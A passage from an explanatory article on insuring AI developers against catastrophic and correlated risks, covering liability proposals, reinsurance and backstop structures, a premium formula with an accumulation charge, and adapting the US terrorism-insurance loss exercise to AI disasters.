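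No set of layers could pay for human extinction. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest covering smaller disasters that tend to have the same causes as extinction would, so that insurers have a reason to prevent them. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after such disasters, to make developers pay for the larger risk they took. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how large that risk was, and that developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer.

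Leung and colleagues compare six ways to deal with customer correlation, listed in the order they expect them to appear. The last column covers what each would do for a pool of developers.

| Structure | How it helps with customers' losses | Effect on a developers' pool |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' promises to cover some of their customers' legal costs | Reduces uncertainty about claims such as copyright | Increases members' losses |
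| Customers using models from several developers | Makes customers less dependent on one model | Makes one failure cheaper, but not a failure of every model |
| A captive or mutual for similar customers | Members keep routine losses and buy cover for large ones | Developers could form one too, but with far fewer members |
| A reinsurance pool | Spreads large losses among insurers | Could provide outside money if insurers limit their other AI risks |
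| Catastrophe bonds | Move the largest losses to investors | The same, if investors accept a trigger |
| A government backstop | Pays what private money cannot | The same, but can reward developers for failing together |

Customers already use the first two. Leung and colleagues think the government backstop carries the greatest moral hazard. They expect the backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. In the near term, they expect insurers to limit or exclude losses from a model provider's failure, and think some industries may try captives. If they are right, customers will have less insurance of their own and more reason to sue developers.

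### Charging for what developers share

A pool could also charge members more for depending on the same things. Trout and colleagues give a pricing formula for companies that use AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms measure how costly failures are, how often they happen and how much the company uses AI, and together they give the expected loss. The next two adjust for the system's safeguards and the company's industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for losses that could strike many policyholders at once. If the expected loss is $1 million, the accumulation charge is 30% of that loss, the profit margin is 10% of the premium, and there are no other adjustments, the premium is about $1.44 million. The paper describes accumulation as the most uncertain part of the price.

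Developers would need a charge for correlated risk because a premium based only on expected losses ignores it. Suppose one of the six developers replaces a shared training method with its own, equally risky method. Its yearly chance of a catastrophe is still 1%, so its premium stays the same. But a failure of the shared method would now affect only five developers, and the worst loss would fall from $120 billion to $100 billion. If outside investors set aside enough money to cover the worst loss and required an extra annual return of 5 percentage points on it, the change would save the group $1 billion a year. That developer should receive at least part of the saving.

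The charge could do harm if it applied to shared safety techniques. In the earlier example, a technique that halved every developer's risk prevented $100 million of expected damage a year at each of them, although it made all the remaining failures coincide. If sharing the technique added more than $100 million a year to each developer's premiums, they might reject it. The pool should charge for a shared supplier or software package when an equally safe alternative exists, and be much more cautious about charging for shared protections.

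Insurers in other industries use large price differences to reward a policyholder's own safety. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A charge for shared dependencies would also require the pool to know which vendors, software and evaluators each member uses, and that list would be very useful to an attacker trying to break into all six companies. The members that paid the most might leave, and so might the safest members if they thought the price was too high. Trout recommends compulsory insurance partly because it stops safer developers from dropping out.

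### Pricing disasters that have not happened

All these prices depend on estimates of losses that have never occurred. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose to produce such estimates by copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance program. Once a year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

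In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud company with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then work out how much of the damage they would pay for and how much the government would pay for. Modelled losses can exceed $240 billion, as they did for an attack on nuclear plants.

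An AI version could test whether reinsurers' other business is as unrelated to AI as the pool needs it to be. The Treasury could describe the same flaw causing a catastrophe at one developer, then at three, then at all six. Each reinsurer would add up its losses from the developers' pool, from the developers' customers' policies and from its own investments. If the total rose much faster than the number of developers, the reinsurer should offer the pool less cover. The Treasury receives only combined, anonymous results, so the pool would have to ask its reinsurers for their individual figures.

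Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could spread further than most terrorist attacks and that the estimates might be rough. They argue that even a rough estimate would help people find weaknesses and prepare for them, and that the exercise is cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. But the insurers estimate only the cost of a disaster, not its likelihood. Even with a perfect cost estimate for a failure at all six developers, the pool's members wouldn't know whether to expect one every 200 years or every 2,000.

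The Treasury could begin without a new law by choosing a suitable scenario for the existing exercise. Trout and colleagues suggest a terrorist attack that uses AI. A mutual would learn more from a scenario in which several developers have an accident, but that falls outside a program that Congress created for terrorism.
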